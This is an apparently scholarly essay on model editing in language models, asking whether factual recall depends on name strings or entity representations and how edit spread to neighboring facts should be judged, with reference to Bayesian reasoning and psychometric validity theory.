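The best-known early evidence comes from BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in blanks. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) had it predict the native languages of French-speaking actors. It predicted "French" for Jean Marais but "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, "Spanish" for Sylvia Lopez and "Albanian" for Orane Demazis. Each wrong answer is a reasonable guess from the name.

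To measure the effect, they removed questions whose answers could be guessed from a name from LAMA, a standard test of factual knowledge. First they deleted questions whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. Then they asked BERT which language, city or country each part of a person's name is typical of, and deleted the question if the correct answer was among BERT's top three predictions. This second filter removed 58% of the questions about native languages.

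BERT's accuracy fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after both. Poerner and colleagues used another version of the system as a control for whether the remaining questions were simply harder. In it, they replaced the written name with a vector for the entity itself, taken from a separate model trained on Wikipedia. Its accuracy fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%. So BERT did rely on names, though it still answered a fifth of the remaining questions without such obvious help from them.

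BERT also relied on a shortcut other than names. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a second set of questions with the same relations as LAMA, but made every answer to a given relation equally common. BERT's accuracy was 30.36% on LAMA and 16.47% on the new set, where it kept giving the answers that are common in LAMA. For each relation, its five most frequent answers made up 52% of its predictions on the new questions, although the five most common correct answers covered less than 8% of them. The distribution of its answers was similar even when the subject was hidden, and for more than half of the relations, the correlation with its answers to the full questions was above 0.6. Much of BERT's apparent recall therefore depended on the wording of the question, regardless of the subject.

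The shortcuts found in BERT, an older model that is small by current standards, also affect the data behind ROME. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined the 1,209 CounterFact facts that Meng and colleagues had used for causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, all of which the model completed correctly. They judged that 510 of the answers (42%) probably relied on shortcuts such as the look of a name. They also counted 365 facts about subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorized them. The two groups may overlap.

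Saynova and colleagues then built separate sets of examples for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. For examples of shortcuts, they used invented people, about whom the models can't have memorized anything, and kept the answers that a model gave consistently across rewordings of the prompt. For examples of exact recall, they kept correct, consistent answers about well-known subjects where they detected no shortcut.

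Tracing again pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network for exact recall, but for shortcuts and guesses, late feed-forward layers at the last token of the prompt were critical. This complicates the inference from edits, because name-based guessing, the clearest example of recall by lexical cues, seems to rely heavily on a part of the network that ROME doesn't edit. If a ROME edit spreads from Montesquieu to Montesquiou, the mechanism is probably different from the one that led BERT to call Ceccaldi a native speaker of Italian.

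### From names to entities, layer by layer

A more direct approach is to check whether an unedited model internally represents names or the entities they stand for. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) did this in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, using about 160,000 sentences and five models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3 8B. For each mention of an entity, they recorded the activations at the last token of the name. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well activations for the same entity clustered together and stayed apart from those for other entities.

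Some names were ambiguous, such as "Georgia", which can be a country or an American state. In Llama-2 7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at layer 0, the input vectors before any processing, to 0.87 at layer 8, where the two Georgias were clearly separate. For entities with several names, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.81 over the same layers. This is good evidence against the pure string hypothesis, because names ended up grouped by the entity they referred to, even when two entities shared a name or one entity had several.

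Llama-2 7B still scored only about 0.5 when an entity's names were very different, as with the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. The clustering of different names for one entity became weaker again in later layers, perhaps because the model was by then preparing to predict the next word.

The experiment also gave the models favorable conditions. The words after a name can't affect its activations, so Sakata and colleagues fed in each sentence twice and used the activations from the second mention, which could reflect the whole sentence. A prompt such as "The mother tongue of Montesquieu is" gives the name only once. The researchers also reduced the activations to 20 dimensions with a method designed to find the directions that best separate labeled groups. The activations contain information about entities, but the model may not use it.

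One of their tests suggests that it can. They inserted the activations for a mention of, say, San Diego into a question asking whether a placeholder referred to San Diego or San Francisco. With activations from early layers, Llama-2 13B answered correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The 20 dimensions may also explain why edits often miss aliases. Yan and colleagues found that in layer 5 of Llama-2 7B, the keys for rephrased names overlapped little with the keys for the original names, yet Sakata and colleagues found that different names for one entity cluster well a few layers later. These findings are compatible because a model may represent two names as the same person in a few directions while the rest of the activations, which also affect the key, still differ. A ROME edit made under one name would then mostly not carry over to the other, even though the model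 had connected them.

*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) tried to reconstruct an entity's full name from the activations at its last token. With Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, this recovered the exact name in 93% of cases using layer 20, or 64% when the name appeared without context. So by the middle layers, the activations at a last token such as "-ovsky" contain much more than that token's spelling. However, they may still represent the full name only as a string. The success rate depended mainly on how frequent the entity was rather than on how many tokens its name had, which is a better hint that the activations contain something beyond spelling.

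*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) makes the stronger claim that single neurons in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B act as entries for particular entities. One neuron in layer 2 was the top match for most spellings and phrasings of "Barack Obama", another for variants of "FBI", and a neuron in layer 1 for Paris in several languages. When the experimenters suppressed such neurons, the model lost its knowledge of the corresponding entity in 131 of 200 cases.

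The spellings of Obama's name share most of their letters, so that example is weak evidence on whether the effect depends on similar strings. The acronym is better evidence, because "FBI" has no word in common with the bureau's full name. But these are three showcase examples, and about a third of the 200 entities failed the suppression test.

### Facts under altered names

The relevant test of recall is whether the model gives the same answer when the same subject goes by a different name. Sakata and colleagues tested this in Llama-2 7B by asking when organizations were founded and where they are headquartered. They used 20 organizations whose names look alike and 20 whose names look very different. On average, the model gave its most common answer for 71% of an organization's names in the first group and 39% in the second. They measured agreement rather than correctness, so part of the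 difference may come from obscure names that the model had never learned.

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) ran a larger test of the same kind on 13 models, including proprietary ones. It changed only the subject's name in each question. The models were most consistent when only the name's punctuation, capital letters or accents changed. They were much less consistent with alternative names and abbreviations, and errors such as misspellings fell in between. Longer alternative names gave more consistent answers than other alternatives, possibly because they keep some of the original words. Even the strongest models weren't fully consistent.

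The string hypothesis predicts this ordering, which comes from unedited models. The ordering also fits a model that has records for entities but hasn't learned every name for them, since an unusual abbreviation is rarer in training text than a variant with a missing accent. To separate the two explanations, a study would need alternative names that differ in spelling but are equally common.

Similar spelling can also mislead a model about what kind of thing a name refers to. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) collected real human names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, an organization, a syndrome, a bacterium or a mineral. It put them into sentences that fit either meaning, which produced about 60,000 test items. On these items, models can mistake the person for the thing the name resembles. But the sentences are deliberately ambiguous, and for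 an unfamiliar surname the spelling may be the only evidence the model has.

The name seems to matter little when there is other evidence. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) used prompts in which the surrounding text determines which fact the model has to recall. Replacing the English names with Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese ones changed the accuracy of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models by only about one percentage point. Real names also had no consistent advantage over invented ones. These results show that models can recall facts without relying on the form of a name, but they don't show what models do when the name is the only evidence.

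### Which pattern would settle it?

Nearly all of these findings are compatible with the entity hypothesis. A language model receives only text, so its first representation of Montesquieu has to be of the string. It can't distinguish the two Georgias at layer 0 because the same token always has the same input vector. If later layers work out which Georgia the text is about, early keys that depend on spelling are just the first stage of identifying an entity. An edit at that stage may spread to similar names because it acts before the model has identified the entity.

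This reply is reasonable for early layers, but it implies that the model has told the entities apart by some layer, and that edits after that layer shouldn't spread more to similar names. For ambiguous names in Llama-2 7B, that would be about layer 8. The reply works less well for aliases. The 39% agreement rate suggests that for many organizations with very different names, no later layer connects the names reliably enough to produce the same answer.

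An experiment could test this by editing the same facts with several editors in several layers. In each case, it would measure the extra spread to a neighbor with a similar name, compared with an equally related and equally familiar neighbor whose name is different. The three accounts predict different results:

| Account | ROME, early layer | ROME, later layer | Fine-tuning, later layer | Errors in the unedited model |
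|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall depends on lexical cues | Extra spread | Extra spread | Extra spread | Favor similar names |
| The model reads the name first and settles the entity later | Extra spread | None | None | No clear pattern |
| The spread comes from how ROME writes | Extra spread | Extra spread | None | No clear pattern |

The last column matters because it involves no editing. If recall depends on lexical cues, an unedited model that doesn't know a fact about Montesquiou should often give Montesquieu's answer instead, and the pairs it confuses should be the same pairs between which edits spread. This part of the test should use facts that the model doesn't know well, since it will get well-known facts right under any of the three accounts. The correct answer should also differ between the two subjects. Both of these men spoke French, so asking about their mother tongue wouldn't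 reveal whether the model had confused them, but asking which century they lived in would.

The results could also differ between subjects. A model might identify the entity early for famous people but never for obscure ones. The first account would then be right about the famous people and the second about the obscure ones.

Hase and colleagues have already done much of this experiment. They edited GPT-J across its layers with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of constrained fine-tuning, but they used CounterFact's neighbors, which seldom have names like the edited subject's. Repeating the procedure with matched pairs of similar and dissimilar names would show in which layers, and for which editors, the extra spread disappears.

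## When should an edit change facts about a neighbor?

Every neighbor test assumes that the neighbor's facts should stay the same after the edit. This is reasonable for most of CounterFact's neighbors. If Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue turned out to be English, that would be no reason to doubt that Michel Rocard's was French.

An edit should sometimes change what a model predicts about a neighbor. Marie Curie shared much of her husband's research, so anyone who learned that Pierre Curie had worked in medicine should think it more likely that she had too. If a model edited to place Pierre in medicine also gave "medicine" a higher probability for Marie, the change would be reasonable, but a specificity test that included her would count it against the edit.

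A model could have a separate record for each person and still have learned that some facts about different people are connected. The entity hypothesis in its pure form predicts almost no shift for anyone except the edited subject, so it needs a correction for cases where the new fact justifies a change in a neighbor. A neighbor's shift is evidence against the hypothesis only to the extent that it differs from the shift the new fact justifies.

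### How far should a neighbor move?

Bayes' rule gives the size of the justified shift for someone who accepts the new fact. Let E be the new fact about the edited subject. Learning E multiplies the odds that the neighbor has the new object rather than the old one by

P(E | neighbor has the new object) / P(E | neighbor has the old object)

The logarithm of this ratio is the justified value of Δ, so it can be compared directly with the shift that an edit causes.

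One edit changes the maker of Windows 2000 from Microsoft to Google, and the neighbor is Windows Vista. Another changes the mother tongue of the poet Robert de Montesquiou from French to English, and the neighbor is Montesquieu, who has a similar name but was not related to him. The table gives invented degrees of belief, as chances in a million, for a reader who hasn't yet learned the new fact. It assumes that only two answers are possible.

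| | Windows 2000 and Windows Vista | Montesquiou and Montesquieu |
|---|---|---|
| New answer true of both | 400 | 2 |
| New answer true of the edited subject only | 600 | 998 |
| New answer true of the neighbor only | 600 | 998 |
| Old answer true of both | 998,400 | 998,002 |
| Neighbor's probability of the new answer, before | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Neighbor's probability of the new answer, after | 40% | 0.2% |
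| Justified shift, Δ | 6.5 | 0.7 |

Once the reader learns E, only the first two rows are still possible. For Vista, there are 400 chances that Google made both products and 600 that it made only Windows 2000, so the probability that Google made Vista is 400/1,000, or 40%. For Montesquieu, the same calculation gives 2/1,000. The two neighbors started at the same probability and ended at very different ones because versions of an operating system usually have the same maker, while one writer's mother tongue is almost unrelated to another's.

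Even after this large shift, Microsoft is still the more likely maker of Vista. But if the 400 and 600 were swapped, Google would have a 60% probability and become the right answer. The right answer depends on whether it's more plausible that Google made the whole Windows line or just one version.

Similar names can also be evidence. The word "Windows" in both names indicates a product line, but the "2000" in Mirage 2000 is not evidence of who makes the jet. The edit that spread from one iPhone to another may have been partly justified, since "iPhone" also indicates a product line. A shared surname can indicate a family, and families usually share a language, so someone who didn't know whether Montesquiou and Montesquieu were related should shift by more than 0.7. A test can show that an edit follows lexical cues without justification only if the names are alike by coincidence and the model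 knows enough about the subjects to treat them as unrelated.

### Why the correct revision is underdetermined

The numbers in the table are made up, and real ones are hard to find. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that the facts alone often don't determine how a model should respond to an edit. Philosophers study the same problem, which they call belief revision, and have never agreed on a single theory. Hase and colleagues use Bayesian reasoning as their standard and list 12 open problems, several of which affect neighbors.

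The right conclusion to draw from a new fact depends on background beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green apple is some evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of that evidence depends on how many objects are still unseen. The apple settles the question if it was the last one, but it is almost no evidence if there are billions more. Similarly, two people with different beliefs about the software industry can rationally disagree about who made Windows Vista. Judging an edited model's answer would therefore require knowing what the model believed about product lines before the edit, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked this.

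New information can also fit several possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is. If Google had made Windows 2000, it might have made only that version of Windows, which would change one product but require an odd business arrangement, or it might have made every version, which would avoid that arrangement but differ from our world in more ways.

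Another problem is that an editor receives a statement without its source. If the statement corrected one entry in a product catalog, the probability for Vista should hardly change. If it came from a report that Google had secretly owned the Windows business all along, "Google" should become the answer for Vista too.

Asking people to label the correct shifts wouldn't fully solve this. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate. This should change the probability that the species is venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much, and averaging their estimates could hide a split between two groups.

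It's also uncertain whether a standard for rational belief applies to language models at all. Some researchers describe a model as a database, and someone who corrects one row of a database normally wants the other rows to stay the same. On that view, the justified shift for Vista is zero. Others think a model simulates the many people who wrote its training text, so it's unclear whose beliefs an edit should change.

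These problems don't make every shift defensible. Someone who knows that Montesquieu and Montesquiou were unrelated would need very strange background beliefs to infer from the poet's mother tongue that the philosopher's was probably English. Underdetermination is a serious problem for neighbors like Vista, but a minor one for most pairs of unrelated people.

### A comparison with an ideal reasoner

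Hase and colleagues lacked correct answers, so they built an artificial world in which they could calculate them. They took names and relations from Wikidata and made some facts depend on others. For example, a person's place of education affected their likely occupation. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens containing 100,000 facts from this world, and trained a transformer with 83 million parameters on it from scratch.

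Their ideal reasoner is a Bayesian model that counts sentences in the same corpus. It treats an edit as extra sentences stating the new fact, either 1,000 of them or just enough to raise the fact's probability to 95%.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that a woman can have attended only one of two universities, and that eight sentences in the corpus name the first and two name the second. The Bayesian model adds one to each count as its starting assumption, so the second university has a probability of 3/12, or 25%. An edit worth 1,000 sentences raises this to 1,003/1,012, or 99.1%. If 70% of the second university's graduates are politicians, compared with 10% of the first's, the probability that she is a politician was

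0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 25%

before the edit and is

0.991 × 0.7 + 0.009 × 0.1 = 69%

afterward. Her most likely occupation should change, although the edit didn't mention it.

Hase and colleagues edited the transformer with a rank-one form of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. They compared its answers with the ideal reasoner's on 5,000 test cases. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed before editing and the percentage that agreed after. The last column covers only the edits after which the ideal reasoner's answer to the related question changed.

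| Question | All edits | Edits that should change the related fact |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96 → 100 | 90 → 100 |
| A related fact about the same subject | 93 → 76 | 97 → 1 |
| The same relation, another subject | 92 → 91 | 91 → 90 |
| The related relation, another subject | 92 → 92 | 98 → 98 |

When a related fact should have changed, the edited model gave the right answer only 1% of the time. In one example, changing where Grace Stone Coates had studied should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't change its answer to politician. Across all such edits, the average gap between the model's probability for the related fact and the ideal reasoner's grew from 0.34 to 0.59.

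These edits changed too little. The answers about other subjects hardly changed, so the edits would score nearly perfectly on a specificity test alone.

The experiment can't show whether models handle justified spread between subjects. For basic facts such as education, the ideal reasoner keeps separate counts for each person, so learning where one person studied doesn't change its answer for another. Under the same design, the justified shift for Windows Vista would be exactly zero. Hase and colleagues mention a possible extension to a hierarchical model, which would share evidence between related cases. It could learn from many product lines how often all the versions have the same maker, and estimates like the 400 and 600 in the earlier table would then come from data. They also warn that their transformer is small and that a larger one might revise its answers better.

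### What the metrics count as damage

The Neighborhood Score does not fall after a justified shift if the old object remains more probable than the new one, while neighborhood KL divergence rises with any shift, justified or not. The table shows both metrics for Vista, for which the justified probability of "Google" was 40%. The last column measures how far the edited model diverges from that target instead of from the unedited model.

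| Probability of "Google" after the edit | Passes NS? | Divergence from the unedited model (nats) | Divergence from the target (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (no change) | Yes | 0 | 2.09 |
| 40% | Yes | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | No | 2.29 | 0.75 |

NKL gives a perfect score to an editor that leaves Vista untouched and counts an ideal reasoner's change as considerable damage. Measured against the target, leaving Vista untouched is the worst of the three results, because the model still gives almost no probability to an answer that should have 40%. NS scores the first two results the same. It would also fail an ideal reasoner in the version of the example where the justified probability was 60%.

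One remedy is to score models against a target, as Hase and colleagues did, but someone has to supply the target. A cruder remedy is to sort facts in advance. For each edit, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* uses one set of facts that should change and another that should stay the same. On RippleEdits, typical editors made the desired change to an average of 62.53% of the facts in the first set, but they also turned an average of 64.74% of those in the second set from right to wrong. Disagreements about which spread is justified can't explain that much damage. But the labels are all or nothing, so they can't represent a case like Vista's maker, where a new answer should become more probable without replacing the current one.

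NKL is safest with neighbors whose facts the edit gives almost no reason to change, such as people known to be unrelated when the edit changes someone's mother tongue. Products from the same line, or colleagues who worked together, need a separate target for how much their facts should shift.

### The causal account of validity

Disagreement about which facts about neighbors an edit should change is partly disagreement about what makes any test valid. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) give a deliberately simple definition, in which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results.

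Borsboom's dissertation *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* explains why a test can correlate with an attribute without measuring it. The loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning may be perfectly correlated, because both depend on the same electrical discharge and its distance, but a device that measures the thunder still doesn't measure the lightning. In a valid test, the intended attribute affects the result and other attributes don't.

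On the causal account, edits look like the evidence that psychologists lack. Borsboom writes that a researcher who could change an attribute at will and produce effects of any required size would have the strongest possible evidence of validity. He doesn't require such evidence, because nobody can adjust a person's intelligence and see whether the test score follows. An editor apparently can adjust what a model holds about Montesquieu and then check the answers. This is the best argument for the causal account in this field, because it replaces reasoning from correlations with an experiment.

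The experiment works only if the edit changed the intended attribute rather than overriding it from another layer. The attribute also has to exist. If the model has no separate record for Montesquieu, the prompt can't measure one, however reliably the answers respond to an edit.

Borsboom and his co-authors say that validation should study the processes by which an attribute affects the results, not the attribute's relations to other attributes. On this account, the question about neighbors is how the edit changed the answer about Vista, not whether a rational person would revise their opinion of Vista. The edit might have changed what the model holds about both products, in which case each prompt could still be a valid measure of its own product. Or the prompt about Vista might be measuring what the model holds about Windows 2000, in which case it isn't a valid measure for Vista. Tracing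 the change through the network could distinguish these possibilities, but comparing the final answers could not.

### The network account

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) presents the older view that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a set of lawful relations to other constructs and to observations. On this view, a test is valid if its results relate to other results as the theory predicts.

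In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) defends this account for broad capabilities of language models, such as reasoning. He argues that researchers should write down how reasoning relates to other capabilities, for instance that it should correlate with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence, before they build benchmarks and check the correlations. His main objection to the causal account is that it requires reasoning to exist inside the model as a real attribute, which current methods for examining a model's internals can't establish.

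This objection is weakest for single facts. Freiesleben himself cites Meng and colleagues' work on facts about places as an example of a narrow mechanism that may partly support the realist view. So the causal account could suit a fact like Montesquieu's mother tongue even if it is too demanding for an ability like reasoning.

Someone who says that Google made Windows 2000, but draws no conclusions about who sold it or who wrote its code, seems to have learned a sentence and not a fact. The network account can explain this, because on that account holding a fact includes having suitable expectations about related facts. Some spread is therefore part of a successful edit, and the 1% result for related facts would show that the edits failed to install the new fact properly. On the causal account, the same edits might have changed exactly one attribute, as intended.

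Borsboom objects that psychological theories are too vague for this purpose, because many different constructs would fit the few relations they specify. Freiesleben replies that this is a limit of human testing, since it is hard to give one person hundreds of tests but easy to run more benchmarks on a model. The reply is stronger for facts, because a model can answer thousands of questions about a subject like Windows.

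A more serious danger is that the theory can be adjusted after the fact. Freiesleben notes that when results and theory conflict, the fault may lie in the measurement, the theory or both. If an edit to Windows 2000 also changes the maker of the Mirage 2000, a defender of the editor could say that the model's own network links things called "2000", so the spread fits that network. Freiesleben would start with theories of human abilities, so that words keep their usual meanings, and he thinks researchers should usually doubt the benchmark first. For facts, this means researchers should predict the spread before making the edit, based on how products and makers are related in the world. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes evaluating a theory separately from validating a test, which would also help. Researchers could first study how an unedited model's answers about Microsoft products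 depend on one another, then judge the editor against those findings.

The same results would lead to different conclusions under the two accounts. The table applies when the edit to Windows 2000 succeeded on its own prompt.

| Result | Causal account | Network account |
|---|---|---|
| Vista shifts by about the justified amount | Acceptable or not, depending on how the change reached the answer | The edit behaved as the theory predicts |
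| The Mirage 2000 shifts as much as Vista | Something other than knowledge of the jet affects the answer, or the edit changed that knowledge too | Conflicts with the theory, so suspect the editor or the prompt first |
| Neither shifts | Consistent with a precise edit | The edit installed the new fact incompletely |

The causal and network accounts disagree most when a neighbor shifts by the right amount for the wrong reason. In the approximation used for ROME, an edit whose full effect is 10 in log-odds moves a neighbor by 6.5 if the overlap coefficient p is 0.65. If Vista's key happened to have that overlap, the model's answer about Vista would move to the justified 40% even if the model had learned nothing about product lines. An investigator who follows the causal account would look for the overlap and reject the result. One who follows the network account would accept it at first and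 discover the mistake only by testing other products that have similar overlap but a different maker.
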